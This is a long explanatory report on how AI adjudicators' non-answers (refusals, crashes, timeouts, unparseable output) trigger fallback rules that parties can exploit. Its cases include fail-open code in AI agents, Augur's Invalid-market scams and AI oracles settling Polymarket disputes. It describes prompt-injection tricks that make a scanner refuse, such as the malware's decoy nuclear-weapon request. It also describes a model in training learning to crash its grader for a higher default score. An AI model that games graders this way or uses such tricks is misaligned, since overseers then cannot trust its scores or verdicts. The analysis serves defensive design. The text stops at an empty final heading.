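# When an AI adjudicator's refusal or error becomes an exploitable outcome

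## What a non-answer is and who gains from one

AI systems now grade essays, settle bets, scan code for malware and score the outputs of other AI systems during training. Sometimes a system reaches no decision because it declines to look at the material, crashes, or returns text that the next program cannot read. Something still has to happen to the essay or the bet, so the outcome depends on a fallback rule that may have been written with little thought. Anyone who would do better under that rule than under the system's decision has a reason to make the system fail.

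Speed cameras are an everyday case. In New York City, a driver caught by a camera near a school going more than 10 miles per hour over the limit gets a $50 ticket only if the camera system can identify the plate. *Comptroller Lander's Audit Finds Speed Cameras Reduce Speeding & Crashes* (New York City Comptroller, 2024) reports that the system rejected 1,076,182 incidents between January and June 2023, 22% of everything it captured, because the plate was missing, temporary or covered. At $50 each, that comes to about $54 million. Some of those drivers presumably had an innocent temporary plate, but the use of missing and temporary plates had grown by over 5,000% since 2019, which legitimate paperwork would not explain. *New AI ANPR camera tech exposes UK 'ghost' number plate epidemic* (Jervis) reports that as many as one car in 15 in Britain may carry a plate that defeats cameras.

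### Verdicts and non-answers

An *adjudicator* is a system, usually an AI in this report, whose verdict on a case has consequences for someone. A *verdict* is a usable decision from the available options, such as yes or no for a fact-checker, a number from 1 to 5 for an essay grader, or allow or block for a filter.

Most of the adjudicators at issue run on language models, which are programs trained on a very large body of text to predict what text comes next, then trained further to follow instructions. A language model replies in text that can vary from one run to the next, so a program that relies on it has to work out the decision from that text. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traced what happens to such replies at 496 places in 40 popular open-source AI agents. It found that 48% of the outputs steered the program or ran as code, and that 73% of those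 never reached a person.

A *language-model judge* is a language model used as an adjudicator. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the model receives one or two pieces of text and an instruction about what to decide, then returns a label from a small fixed set. Researchers widely use such judges in place of human raters because the models are cheap and fast.

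*Prompt injection* means placing text in the material a model reads in order to change what the model does. It works because current models do not reliably separate trusted instructions from untrusted content, according to the security company ESET. Whoever supplies a case to an AI adjudicator can therefore often influence whether it reaches a verdict.

A *non-answer* is any end to a case without a verdict. It comes in five forms.

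| Form | What happens | What the calling program receives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refusal | The model, or a filter around it, treats the content as forbidden | A polite sentence, an empty reply or an error |
| Abstention | The adjudicator is too unsure, usually by a set confidence threshold | "Unclear", or a score below the threshold |
| Malformed output | The model completes a reply that the program cannot turn into a verdict | Text such as "somewhere between 3 and 4" |
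| Crash | The adjudicator, or code around it, stops with an error | An error |
| Timeout | No reply arrives before the deadline | Nothing, and then usually an error |

Refusal and abstention are easy to confuse, since both can read as "I can't help with that". *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) separates them by the model's reason for not answering. A model refuses a request it could fulfil because fulfilling it would be unsafe, and it abstains when it lacks the basis for a reliable answer, for example because the evidence is missing or the question rests on a false premise. The two are linked inside the model. Using only harmless questions, Lim and colleagues found a direction in the internal activations of three models, of 8 to 12 billion parameters, that made them abstain more. Pushing the models the opposite way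 made them answer between 72% and 100% of a set of harmful requests. This gives an operator who tries to reduce abstentions a reason to check whether refusals have weakened too, although the intervention is much cruder than editing a prompt and does not show that every such attempt will weaken them.

From the outside the five forms blur further. According to Microsoft, a prompt that trips its content filter comes back to the calling program as an HTTP 400 error, the web's standard code for a bad request. When the filter catches the model's reply instead, the program usually gets no content, plus a field giving the filter as the reason for stopping. A programmer who writes one branch for "errors" has therefore decided what happens to refusals, probably without thinking about refusals. (Some research on judges now logs verdicts, refusals and malformed replies as three separate outcomes for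 this reason.)

### The fallback rule

The *fallback rule*, written or implicit in code, determines what happens after a non-answer. A *fail-open* rule lets the case through when there is no verdict, and a *fail-closed* rule blocks it. Software engineers have long treated fail-open rules as a hazard. MITRE's *CWE-636*, a 2008 entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, covers products that drop to a less secure state when something goes wrong. It attributes this design to a desire to "fail functional", which keeps the product running and support costs down.

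Every adjudicator has a fallback rule, including those whose designers never wrote one. When a call to a model fails, most programming languages raise an exception, a signal that interrupts the normal run of the code. If the programmer catches the exception, the function still has to return something. If nobody catches it, the program stops and the case stays where it was, with the payment unsent or the upload already live. Either way somebody gets an outcome. A few lines of pseudocode show how little it takes:

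```
verdict = "allow"
try:
    reply = ask_model(case, timeout = 10 seconds)
    if reply == "deny":
        verdict = "deny"
except any_error:
    write_to_log("no reply")
return verdict
```

Only an exact "deny" blocks a case here. A refusal, a timeout, or "Deny." with a capital letter and a full stop all leave the first line in force. Whoever wrote this code probably thought of that line as a starting value, but it is also the fallback rule. If the code began with "deny" and looked for an exact "allow", each of these failures would block the case instead.

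Real systems contain code much like this. STORM, a research agent in the sample that Weng and colleagues studied, asks a model whether a user's topic is appropriate and requests a "Yes." or a "No.", then rejects the topic only if the reply starts with "No". The check therefore fails open on a refusal, approving the topic, and it also approves the topic if the model replies with a lowercase "no". If the same function raises an exception, it fails closed and rejects the topic.

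Gemini CLI, a coding agent, has an optional safety check in which a model judges whether a proposed action complies with a security policy. The function returns ALLOW if the model's reply is empty or cannot be parsed, or if the request fails. Five of its six return paths allow the action. Two later guards would block the action if the check threw an error, but they never take effect because the function catches every failure and returns an ordinary ALLOW.

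Weng and colleagues found what they call fail-open handling in 30 of the 40 systems. Their category is a bit wider than the definition above because it includes any default that replaces an invalid reply, even one that blocks an action. For example, it includes an agent called JARVIS, which runs no tool when a reply lacks a "yes". The number of systems that fail open in the strict sense is therefore probably somewhat lower than 30, though still not small.

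Some designers do write down how a non-answer is handled. *PolicyGuard* (Park, Kim and Shim, 2026) describes a filter that stops programmers from pasting passwords and confidential data into AI coding tools. The filter blocks the prompt if the classifier takes longer than 10 seconds, returns something unreadable, hits a network error or gives an unrecognised decision. The paper's reason is that a leak is irreversible, while a false alarm only annoys a developer. The main test departed from this rule: 93 of the 927 replies were not in the required format, and a second extraction step recovered decisions from them. Applied literally, the rule would have blocked all 93 prompts regardless of what was in them, so the reported false-alarm rate of 3.0% is for a more lenient system than the one in the design section.

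A fallback rule can also pass the case to another adjudicator. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026), a test of what models know about early literacy, scores multiple-choice answers by pattern matching and sends only the unreadable ones to a language-model judge. Each row in the results records which method produced its score, or that neither did, so readers can separate the pattern-matched scores from the judge's. The second adjudicator can also fail, so the rows left unscored still need a rule.

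### When forcing a non-answer pays

An *interested party* is anyone who gains or loses from the outcome, including a model being trained or tested. A *forced non-answer* is one that an interested party caused on purpose, or that a model learned to cause during training.

Suppose that a party receives W if the verdict goes its way and L if it does not, and that it expects to win with probability p. Left alone, the case is worth pW + (1 − p)L to that party on average. Suppose also that the fallback rule gives the party N, its *fallback payoff*, and that causing the non-answer costs k, counting effort, money and any expected penalty. Forcing pays when

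N − k > pW + (1 − p)L.

A bet that refunds half the pot when nobody can settle it might have W = 100, L = 0, N = 50 and k = 5. Forcing a non-answer is then worth 50 − 5 = 45, regardless of the merits of the case. A party with a weak case, p = 0.2, expects only 20 from a verdict, so it does better to force a non-answer. At p = 0.6 it expects 60 from a verdict and does better not to force. The two options are worth the same at p = 0.45.

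That point depends heavily on the fallback rule. If the system fails open and the party wants the case let through, N equals W, and with these numbers the party gains by forcing a non-answer whenever its chance of winning is below 0.95. If the system fails closed, N equals L, and the party being judged never gains by forcing one, though an opponent might.

Forcing a non-answer can also be worthwhile when the method is unreliable. If an attempt works only with probability q and otherwise leaves the ordinary verdict in place, it is worthwhile when q(N − V) > k, where V is the expected value of that verdict. An attempt that works half the time is worthwhile for anyone with p below 0.40, only slightly lower than the 0.45 threshold for one that always works. An unreliable trick that takes little effort is therefore worth trying when failure brings no loss beyond the attempt itself. The comparison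 assumes a party who cares only about the average outcome and judges p correctly. A nervous party might force at a higher p to be sure of the 50, and an overconfident one might not force at all.

Sometimes all a person gains from a non-answer is time. Higgins (2009), in *High-tech corruption joins old-school cheating*, reported on a website that sold students a corrupted file for $5 to submit in place of a finished essay. The site claimed that a professor would need hours or days to notice. The natural fallback is to ask the student to send the file again, which looks neutral and gives no marks away but still gives the student the extra days, which is all they wanted.

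### Why the failures are not random

The inequality implies that parties with weak cases will force non-answers, while parties with strong cases will accept a verdict. With the numbers above, suppose that p is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across a large set of cases and that only the party being judged can force a non-answer. Every party with p below 0.45 does so, and *coverage*, the share of cases on which the adjudicator gives a verdict, drops to 55%. The average chance of winning is 72.5% among the remaining cases but 50% in the whole set, so an analyst who discards the non-answers will think the cases much stronger than they are. Whoever funds the payouts also loses, because the average payment per case rises from 50 to about 62.

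Discarding non-answers can be harmless when nobody is trying to cause them. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), a study of bias in seven language-model judges, found that fewer than 3% of each judge's replies lacked a readable score. The causes of failure were also distributed almost identically across the original and altered texts, differing by no more than one percentage point for each cause. Leaving those replies out could therefore hardly bias the comparison. But nobody in that experiment stood to gain from an unreadable score, so its failure rate is a poor guide to the rate once people learn that they can benefit from the fallback.

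Selection can also occur without any strategy. Bellibatlu and colleagues point out that when a judge refuses sensitive medical material, the missing verdicts are "not missing at random", because which ones are missing depends on the subject matter. Incentives add a second kind of selection, based on how weak the case is, and this kind can grow as more people learn that a refusal can help them.

### Who the interested parties are

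The party being judged is the most obvious one to gain from a non-answer. It usually supplies the material, so it can include something that stops the adjudicator. ESET found a malicious script in which a Russia-aligned group had written a decoy request for help with building a nuclear weapon, apparently to make an AI scanner refuse to read further before it reached the harmful code. For malware, p is the chance that the scanner wrongly passes it. That chance is small against a good scanner, and writing a comment in a file takes almost no effort.

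An opponent or an outsider can also gain. In the worked example, if the opponent receives whatever the first party does not, then at p = 0.6 the first party wants a verdict, but the opponent expects only 40 from one and can net 45 by forcing a non-answer. This is a sign that a fixed split always favours someone. An outsider can gain without having a case before the adjudicator. MITRE gives the example of a network switch, which normally passes traffic only to the machine that should receive it. When the table it uses for this overflows, the switch may start broadcasting to every machine, so an eavesdropper who floods the table with false entries can listen in on other people's traffic. Under a fail-closed rule, an outsider can instead get a rival's legitimate material blocked.

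The operator of the adjudicator also has interests, which people tend to overlook because the operator looks like the victim. The operator chooses the fallback rule, sets any confidence threshold and usually reports how well the system performs. A firm whose claims system leaves a claim unpaid whenever the model times out saves money on every timeout. It doesn't need to cause timeouts to benefit, only to be slow to fix them. An operator can also gain in reputation, because an evaluation that drops the cases its judge refused, or files them as formatting errors, can appear to have had fewer problems than it did.

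The people described so far force a non-answer because they see a payoff, but a model can force one without intent. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, a grader scores each one, and the training algorithm makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Suppose the grading code assigns a default score of 0.5 whenever it crashes, while the model's ordinary answers average 0.3. Any answer that happens to crash the grader then scores above average, and training makes answers like it more common, whether or not the model has a plan or any idea that a grader exists. The same inequality applies, with scores in place of money and k close to zero.

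The difference matters for prevention. New York raised the fine for obscured plates from $65 to $250, which can deter a driver who thinks ahead. A rule against crashing the grader affects training only if it changes the score a crash receives. But training can only reinforce a failure that some sampled answer has already caused, whereas a person can plan one that has never happened. A grader that crashes by accident once in ten thousand answers may look reliable enough to leave alone, but a training run that samples millions of answers will hit that crash hundreds of times, and each time the default score will reward the answer that caused it.

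## Betting markets that paid out on "invalid"

Augur, a betting platform that opened in July 2018, let people bet on almost any question and paid every answer equally when nobody could settle the question. People wrote the questions, traded on them and decided the outcomes without AI. The case is relevant to AI adjudicators because traders could see from the prices what a non-answer was worth, whereas a default score for crashed graders has no price and so can go unnoticed through a whole training run. A similar split survives as the 50-50 payout on some markets that AI systems now help to settle.

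### Shares, reporters and the Invalid outcome

A *prediction market* sells shares in the possible outcomes of a future event. A share pays 1 if its outcome occurs and 0 if it does not, so a buyer who thinks the outcome has a 54% chance should pay at most 0.54. The price is therefore a rough estimate of the outcome's probability. In *SoK*, a review of such markets, Rahman, Al-Chami and Clark contrast these shares with a bookmaker's bet, which is a contract with a named customer at the odds offered at the time. All shares in one outcome are identical, and holders can sell them to anyone before the event.

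The betting platform Augur ran on Ethereum, a public ledger that many computers maintain and that can also run programs. Traders bet in Ethereum's currency, ether (ETH). In *Augur*, the platform's white paper, Peterson, Krug and colleagues (2018) use a market with two outcomes, A and B, to explain how shares are created. Alice offers 0.7 ETH for a share of A, and Bob offers 0.3 ETH for a share of B. The program takes both payments, holds the 1 ETH and issues one share of each outcome, which together make a *complete set*. Whoever holds the winning share at the end swaps it for the 1 ETH, minus fees. The ETH held always covers the payout, and anything one side gains comes from the other.

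Augur had no operator to settle bets, so it relied on its users to report outcomes. Each market's creator named a reporter, who had three days after the market's end time to report what had happened. Anyone who owned Augur's token, REP, could dispute that report by staking tokens on a different outcome, and the required stakes grew from round to round. These token holders were the adjudicator, and those who backed the consensus outcome shared the tokens of those who had backed another.

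Reporters could also report *Invalid*. Under the white paper's rules, they were to do so if a question was ambiguous or subjective, or if nobody knew the answer by the end time. In this report's terms, Invalid was an abstention and the fallback rule was an equal split. Each share paid the cost of a complete set divided by the number of outcomes, regardless of what the holder had paid for it. With three outcomes, each share paid one third of the cost of a complete set.

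### The ether market of March 2019

In March 2019, traders on one of Augur's most active markets bet on which of three bands the price of ether would fall into at the end of the month: $0 to $100, $100 to $1,000, or $1,000 and above. According to the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, the market's trading volume passed 4,000 ETH. The market's details specified the price at the end of March 31 in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), but the market expired at 17:59 UTC, about six hours before that. Because nobody could know the midnight price at 17:59, a reporter who followed the white paper would choose Invalid, even if ether had spent the whole month in the middle band.

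Suppose the middle band trades at 0.90, the low band at 0.08 and the top band at 0.02. These illustrative prices add up to 1, the cost of a complete set.

| Position | Cost | Payout if the middle band wins | Payout if Invalid | Gain or loss if Invalid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1,000 or above | 0.02 | 0 | 0.333 | +0.313 |
| $0 to $100 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.333 | +0.253 |
| $100 to $1,000 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.333 | −0.567 |
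| Against $100 to $1,000 (one share of each other band) | 0.10 | 0 | 0.667 | +0.567 |

The top band is a terrible bet on ether, but it returns almost 17 times its price on an Invalid ruling, which makes it a very good bet when the question is badly written. Betting against the middle band returns a smaller multiple but a larger profit per set. All of that profit comes from the person who paid 0.90 for the middle band, who may well have been right about ether.

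In the inequality from the previous section, W is 1, L is 0 and the fallback payoff is one third. Anyone holding a single outcome with less than a one-in-three chance of winning therefore does better without a verdict. The bet can make sense even when Invalid is unlikely. If the middle band is certain to win whenever the market is valid, a top-band share at 0.02 breaks even at a 6% chance of Invalid, and the bet against the middle band breaks even at 15%.

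Binance pointed out that by March 31 no rational trader expected ether above $1,000, so anyone still buying that outcome was hoping for an Invalid ruling. The price of an outcome with almost no chance of winning is therefore a rough measure of the chance of Invalid. A price of 0.02 implies a 6% chance, and 0.10 implies 30%.

The equal split also made the price of the likely outcome a poor forecast. Binance estimated that buyers of the middle band had on average put in nearly twice as much as the other side, which implies a price of around 0.65. If those buyers had been certain that ether would finish in that band, 0.65 would mean roughly even odds of an Invalid ruling. But some of the discount presumably came from earlier doubt about whether ether would stay above $100, and the average price doesn't show how much.

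### How a creator could profit from the flaw

Any trader could bet on a flawed question, but a market's creator could deliberately write one. Binance calls this a "design flaw attack". The creator sets up a market with one outcome that looks almost certain and at least one that is far-fetched, and gives it an expiry time that conflicts with the question. The creator then trades between several of their own accounts to inflate the volume. Most Augur markets had so little trading that this could make the flawed one the most visible on the platform. The creator then offers shares in the likely outcome at a price that looks like a bargain but is well above one third, and waits for the market to expire.

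Suppose the creator sells the middle band at 0.70. The creator pays the other 0.30 of each complete set and keeps the two remaining bands, which together pay 0.667 if the reporters choose Invalid, for a profit of 0.367 per set. A lower price is more tempting to buyers but puts more of the creator's money at risk. If the middle band is certain to win a valid market, the creator needs a 45% chance of Invalid to break even when selling at 0.70, compared with 15% when selling at 0.90. The flaw therefore has to be clear enough for reporters to act on but obscure enough for buyers to miss, such as an expiry time displayed apart from the question.

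Adding far-fetched outcomes also helps the creator. An Invalid ruling pays the side betting against the favourite 0.5 in a market with two outcomes, 0.667 with three and 0.9 with ten.

The attack could fail. Before the ether market settled, Binance published an analysis suggesting that reporters might choose the middle band if ether was inside it at both the official and the intended time. Reporters had taken the common-sense view before, in a market on which party would control the US House of Representatives after the 2018 midterm elections. That market had more than $2 million in trading volume, and its end date fell before control of the House changed hands. Some traders sold shares in the Democrats, hoping reporters would read the terms literally, but the market eventually settled on the Democrats.

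A creator could also profit from doubts about a market's validity without an Invalid ruling. Binance describes a creator who stirs up these doubts, uses other accounts to buy shares in the likely band cheaply from worried holders, and then lets the market settle normally.

Reporters had reasons to stick to the letter of a question even when they suspected a scam. An Augur guide, *Frequently Asked Questions*, argues that traders can allow for a rigid rule but not an unpredictable one, and that scammers would design new markets around whatever discretion reporters began to use. A reporter who followed the spirit of a question could also lose their stake if the others followed the letter. Honest reporters following their instructions would therefore deliver the payout, so the attacker didn't need to bribe or deceive them.

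### The scale of the problem and the validity bond

Joey Krug, Augur's co-founder and a co-author of the white paper, thought the alarm was overblown. In The Next Web's *Cryptocurrency platform Augur can't fix 'invalid market' scam without huge update* (2019), Krug said this was only the second popular market with this exact issue, after the midterm one, and that both came from the same Ethereum address. In BreakerMag's *Core Developer Says Augur's Working on a Fix for Invalid Market Scam* (2019), he estimated "off the top of my head" that expiry dates accounted for 95% of the misleading markets. One of them was about ether's price at the end of September 2018 but closed on September 3. CryptoSlate's *Binance uncovers design flaw attack for Augur prediction markets* quotes a tweet in which Krug called the story "kinda fake news" because one person had created almost all of these markets.

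Krug had an obvious interest in calming people down, although anyone could check a claim about a shared address on a public ledger. The bigger problem is that one person can cheaply keep opening new markets, so a single author is not very reassuring. Binance found that the same address had already opened a similarly flawed market on ether's price at the end of April, and reported that copycats were appearing.

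The *validity bond* was supposed to make this expensive. Every creator deposited some ETH and lost it if the market ended as Invalid. The bond started at 0.01 ETH, which was also its minimum, and the program adjusted it every week with the aim of keeping Invalid markets at 1% of all those that finished. If x is the share of Invalid markets in the previous week, Peterson and colleagues multiply the bond by

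f(x) = 50x + 1/2 when x is at most 1%, and

f(x) = (100x + 98)/99 when x is above 1%.

The formula halves the bond after a week with no Invalid markets, but doubles it only after a week in which every market was Invalid. At an Invalid rate of 5%, five times the target, the bond grows by about 4% a week and takes around 18 weeks to double. At 10%, it takes about eight weeks. A single week with no Invalid markets then reverses the doubling. Krug called this a bug. The Augur team's post, reproduced in CryptoGlobe's *An overview of the main features of Augur version 2* (2019), described it more gently as a matter of tuning.

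The formula also counts markets without considering how much money is in them. Better tuning would not have fixed this weakness, which seems to me the more serious of the two to look for in similar schemes.

If 100 markets finish in a week and one of them is a large scam, the Invalid rate is exactly on target, so the bond does not change. The bond was also the same for markets of any size, as Binance complained. A creator who sold 1,000 shares of the middle band at 0.70 would make 367 ETH on an Invalid ruling, against a minimum bond of 0.01 ETH. If a flat bond were large enough to deter that creator, anyone who made an honest mistake in a small market could lose the same large sum, and few people would then create small markets.

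Augur's developers couldn't quickly change the rules because they were part of programs already running on Ethereum. In the meantime, Krug proposed adding warnings to the software people used to reach Augur. When Binance looked at the ether market on March 31, one website displayed a warning, but another, nearly identical website did not.

### Making Invalid a tradable outcome

Version 2 of Augur arrived in July 2020, 16 months after the ether market drew attention. The Block's *The new Augur promises to be faster and simpler* (2020) presented the new treatment of Invalid as a defence against scammers. The developers kept the validity bond but limited its fall to 10% per period, so it would take about seven clean periods to halve. They also replaced the equal split. According to Augur's *Trading FAQ*, traders can buy and sell Invalid shares like any others. If the market ends as Invalid,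 each Invalid share pays one DAI, a digital token meant to hold the value of a dollar, and all other shares pay nothing.

In the ether market, a complete set would now contain four shares. Suppose Invalid trades at 0.20, the middle band at 0.72, the low band at 0.06 and the top band at 0.02. The top-band share no longer pays on an Invalid ruling, so it is again only a bet on ether. Someone who expects Invalid pays 0.20 for that share and gets five times their money back if they are right, compared with almost 17 times under the old rule. Someone who believes in the middle band but distrusts the wording can buy both shares for 0.92 and receive 1 unless ether ends up in another band.

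Other people can also use the price of Invalid as a warning. The Augur team's post, as CryptoGlobe reproduces it, suggested that cautious users avoid any market with steady bids for Invalid above 0.2. A trader who spots a flaw while Invalid is still cheap can profit by buying it, which visibly raises the price. Under version 1, a trader who spotted such a flaw bought far-fetched bands, which others could mistake for an odd opinion about ether.

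Spencer Applebaum, an investment analyst also quoted by CryptoGlobe, wrote that the change made the exploit "entirely impossible". That is true of buying cheap shares in losing outcomes, but it looks too strong for a creator who sells the favourite. To issue a new middle-band share, someone has to fund the rest of the complete set, which now includes the Invalid share. If a careless buyer pays 0.90 for the middle band, the creator puts in 0.10 and collects 1 on an Invalid ruling, compared with 0.667 under version 1. The buyer gets nothing, compared with 0.333 before. Version 2 therefore protects people who check the Invalid price but exposes everyone else to larger losses on an Invalid ruling. Augur's list of markets was meant to filter out the risky ones, though the FAQ said that some risk remained.

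Tradable Invalid shares are also awkward on platforms where a program quotes prices from a pool of shares. In *ZIP-9*, a design proposal for the Zeitgeist prediction market, Kliemann notes that Invalid would have to start at a very low price, or traders could profit just by selling it. A price that low requires the pool to hold far more Invalid shares than any others, which ties up the money of whoever supplies them. Every buyer would also have to decide whether to keep the Invalid share as insurance or sell it.

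### Refunding trades or paying a preset split

Returning everyone's money may seem fairer than either version of Augur's rule. Someone who paid 0.02 for the top band would get 0.02 back, and someone who paid 0.90 for the middle band would get 0.90. *Unihedge* (2021) describes a market that works roughly this way. If there is no winner or the reporting process fails, it returns users' funds minus the fees already collected.

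Refunds become difficult once shares have changed hands. *Frequently Asked Questions* gives an example in which Alice puts in 100 ETH and receives 100 Yes shares and 100 No shares. She sells the No shares to Bob for 30 ETH, so her Yes shares have cost her 70. Bob sells the No shares to Carol for 50 ETH, making a profit of 20. If the market then resolves as Invalid, Alice is owed 70 and Carol is owed 50, but the market holds only 100. Bob has the missing 20, and the program cannot take it back.

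Binance proposed a partial fix, an "original buyer warranty" for people who could show that they had paid the program directly and still held all their shares. Alice would get her 70 back. Carol bought from Bob, so she would not qualify, and the 30 left in the pot would not cover the 50 she paid.

Kliemann observes that a full refund is possible only if nobody can leave early with winnings. Preventing this would remove one of the main attractions of a prediction market, that traders can sell as soon as the price moves in their favour. Zeitgeist's proposal therefore uses a preset split, with a fixed payout for each outcome and the payouts adding up to 1. The program can always cover these payouts, and it doesn't need a record of who paid what.

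Kliemann also suggests basing the split on the market's opening odds instead of making it equal. Suppose the middle band opened at 0.90, the bottom at 0.08 and the top at 0.02. Someone who bought the top band at the start would get back 0.02 on an Invalid ruling and gain nothing. But if ether later fell towards $100 and the middle band dropped to 0.50, anyone who bought it then would receive 0.90 on an Invalid ruling. Another option in the proposal is to let the market's creator choose the split, which would give a dishonest creator another way to profit from a flawed question.

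Even if an Invalid ruling refunded every trader in full, traders with losing bets would hope for one. Someone who paid 0.60 for a share now worth 0.05 would get back the full 0.60, so they have a reason to search the question for a flaw. A market's creator could deliberately write in a flaw, bet on the outcome they expected, and point out the flaw only if they lost.

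## AI systems that settle bets and contracts

Polymarket, a prediction market that handled over $33 billion in trades in 2025, still has an answer much like Augur's Invalid, which pays Yes and No shares equally. People vote on its disputed markets, but developers are testing language models to decide such disputes, and some smaller platforms already use them. When a model can't tell who won, traders get the same kind of equal payout as when Augur's reporters chose Invalid, and they have some new ways to cause that result.

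### How Polymarket settles a dispute

An *oracle* supplies real-world outcomes to the program that holds the bets. Most Polymarket markets use an oracle from a project called UMA, which accepts any answer that nobody challenges. According to Polymarket's documentation, anyone can propose an outcome by posting a bond, typically $750, and anyone else has two hours to challenge it by posting the same amount. The first challenge opens a second round of proposals. If someone challenges that round too, holders of UMA's token debate the question for 24 to 48 hours and then vote over about another 48 hours.

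UMA (2025) reports that 98.2% of proposals pass unchallenged and that more than 80% of disputes are about timing. UMA's voters can choose No (P1), Yes (P2), an even split (P3) or "too early" (P4). After an even split, every share pays $0.50. "Too early" covers cases such as a match still in progress and pays nobody.

Polymarket treats both of these non-answers as a loss for the proposer. The challenger gets their bond back plus half of the proposer's, as if they had proved the proposal wrong. A challenger can therefore win without establishing the opposite answer.

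The shares usually matter more than the bonds. Suppose someone proposes No, and a trader holds 10,000 Yes shares that a No result would make worthless. An even split would pay $5,000. If the trader has to make both challenges and both rounds end the same way, they risk $1,500 in bonds to gain $5,000 plus $750 in bounties. Challenging is worthwhile if the chance of an even split is above about 21%. With 100,000 shares, that threshold falls to about 3% because the $750 bond doesn't grow with the bet. UMA can, however, set a different bond for an individual market.

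A market can also stay open for a very long time. OpenZeppelin (2026), a security firm, audited the contract that connects UMA to Polymarket's new version and found no on-chain limit on how long a request can remain unresolved. Each "too early" result leads to another request, and if this keeps happening, only the system's operators can end it.

Voters who settle Polymarket disputes may have money on the answer. Gensyn's *Credibly Neutral AI Oracles* summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation from May 2026, which found that nine accounts held nearly half of the voting power. In more than 300 disputes over the previous year, a voter had an open position in the market they were judging. Gensyn runs a competing platform with AI judges. Vigna (2026), in *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines*, describes a lawsuit alleging that the process is open to manipulation. A voter with a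 losing position could vote for an even split without having to confuse anyone.

Disputed bets can involve large sums. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026) describes a market held up because an interim agreement might not count as "permanent" peace.

### What a model returns when the evidence runs out

A language model can propose an answer for people to challenge, or it can make the final decision. If it fails as a proposer, somebody else can propose an answer, but if it fails as the final decision-maker, the fallback rule determines who gets paid.

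UMA's Optimistic Truth Bot is a proposer that began as an experiment in March 2025. It posted its recommendations publicly alongside those of human proposers, with no money at stake. It can answer Yes, No, 50-50 or "too early". One part searches the web or queries a data service, and another, the overseer, checks the result. The overseer marks an answer unsafe if Polymarket's price implies at least 85% confidence in the opposite outcome (UMA, 2025). After four failed attempts, the bot records "too early", waits five minutes and starts again.

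"Too early" can therefore mean that the event hasn't happened, that a data service is down, or that traders disagree with the bot. If the bot settled real bets, a trader could stall it by holding the price of the wrong outcome above 0.85. Better-informed traders would sell to them at that price, so keeping it there would be expensive in a busy market, but perhaps not in a quiet one.

Market rules can reduce the problem by naming a backup source. EconoTimes' *Polymarket Puts Bitcoin (BTC) Contract on Satoshi Wallets Into Final Review* covers a market that depends on how the data company Arkham labels certain bitcoin wallets. If Arkham shuts down permanently, a consensus of credible sources replaces it. By early December 2026, traders had still challenged two proposals to resolve the market as Yes, so a backup source doesn't prevent disputes about what the main source shows.

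### What the accuracy figures count

Besides UMA's own figures, three tests give some idea of how well models settle markets. *Empirical Evidence in AI Oracle Development* (Vass, Ward and Zintus-art, 2025) tested a system for Chainlink, which sells oracle services. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) tested models on disputed Polymarket cases. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) combined three models and worked out which cases to pass to people.

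| Test | Cases | Best result | How it counts non-answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UMA | Over 3,000 markets | 78% of all markets; 95% without even splits and "too early" | Leaves them out of the higher figure |
| Vass and colleagues | 1,660 Polymarket outcomes | 89.30% | No separate count |
| Wen and colleagues | 259 disputed Polymarket markets | 89.58% agreement with UMA | No separate count; the percentage covers all 259 |
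| Kota | 1,189 questions from Kalshi, a regulated US market | 83.43% of all; 97.87% of the 47.4% that the models would settle alone | Forces a Yes or No; drops models that fail |

If the lower of UMA's two figures counts every excluded market as an error, UMA left out about 18% of markets to reach the higher figure of 95%. UMA attributes the difference to the bot's caution about answers it can't support. That caution is reasonable when the bot only proposes answers, but a platform that let the bot decide would need a rule for settling the excluded markets.

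Vass and colleagues tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on markets with more than $100,000 in trading. The system got 99.7% of sports questions right, but 85.0% on cryptocurrency and 84.3% on politics. The researchers scored answers by exact match, so "unclear" would presumably count as wrong. Heavily traded markets tend to attract more news coverage, so the model probably lacked evidence less often than it would on obscure questions. Chainlink also had a commercial reason to want a good result.

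Wen and colleagues measured how often AI models agreed with UMA's voters, who can themselves be wrong. They began with 558 disputed events and kept the 259 markets that had reached a final result, so they didn't test the models on markets stuck without an answer. Five models each answered three times, and the majority answer counted. DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with UMA in 232 cases. The researchers told the models to use only information from before UMA's decision, but a model with web access may not always have done so.

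The best model was right 57% of the time when predicting from a market's rules whether the market would be disputed, compared with 50% for guessing. That is mildly reassuring about traders hunting for badly worded questions, but not about a market creator who plants a flaw on purpose, because the creator already knows where it is.

All of these tests used models much weaker than the best ones of late 2026, so the error rates are probably out of date. A stronger model can search better and read rules more carefully, but it still can't find a source if none exists.

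### Sending the doubtful cases to people

Kota gave all three models the same packet of up to ten web sources. Each had to return Yes or No with a confidence score, using its "best judgment" if the evidence was ambiguous. A model that failed was excluded from the vote, and a tie counted as No.

Missing evidence also often led models to answer No. One question was whether the S&P 500 share index would rise above 6,699.99 before 2026. The index did, but the sources contained only old forecasts, and all three models answered No because nothing confirmed the rise. A trader holding No would have gained from the missing source, even though no model abstained. Forcing a model to answer doesn't remove the fallback rule, and it makes the fallback harder to find because it looks like an ordinary mistake in the results.

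Kota's routing rule lets the models settle a question only if all three agree and their average confidence is above 0.91, the median. That covers 563 questions, and the models got 551 of them right. The other 626 would go to people. The models would have been right on about 69% of those, so the rule does pick out the harder cases. However, Kota chose the cutoff using the same questions, and nobody reviewed the 626. Letting the models debate was not a good alternative, because it reduced overall accuracy to 76.11%.

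Kota didn't test planted evidence, but suggests that a false source might fool two models and not the third, which would send the case to a person. That helps against someone who wants a false verdict, but forcing a human vote is easier, because it only requires changing one model's answer or making the models less confident. If UMA's token holders cast that vote, an even split is a possible outcome again.

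Kota also proposes letting models abstain. If two abstained and one answered Yes, the case would go to people. This would show when evidence is thin, but it would also give traders a third outcome to try to bring about.

### Fixing the judge in advance

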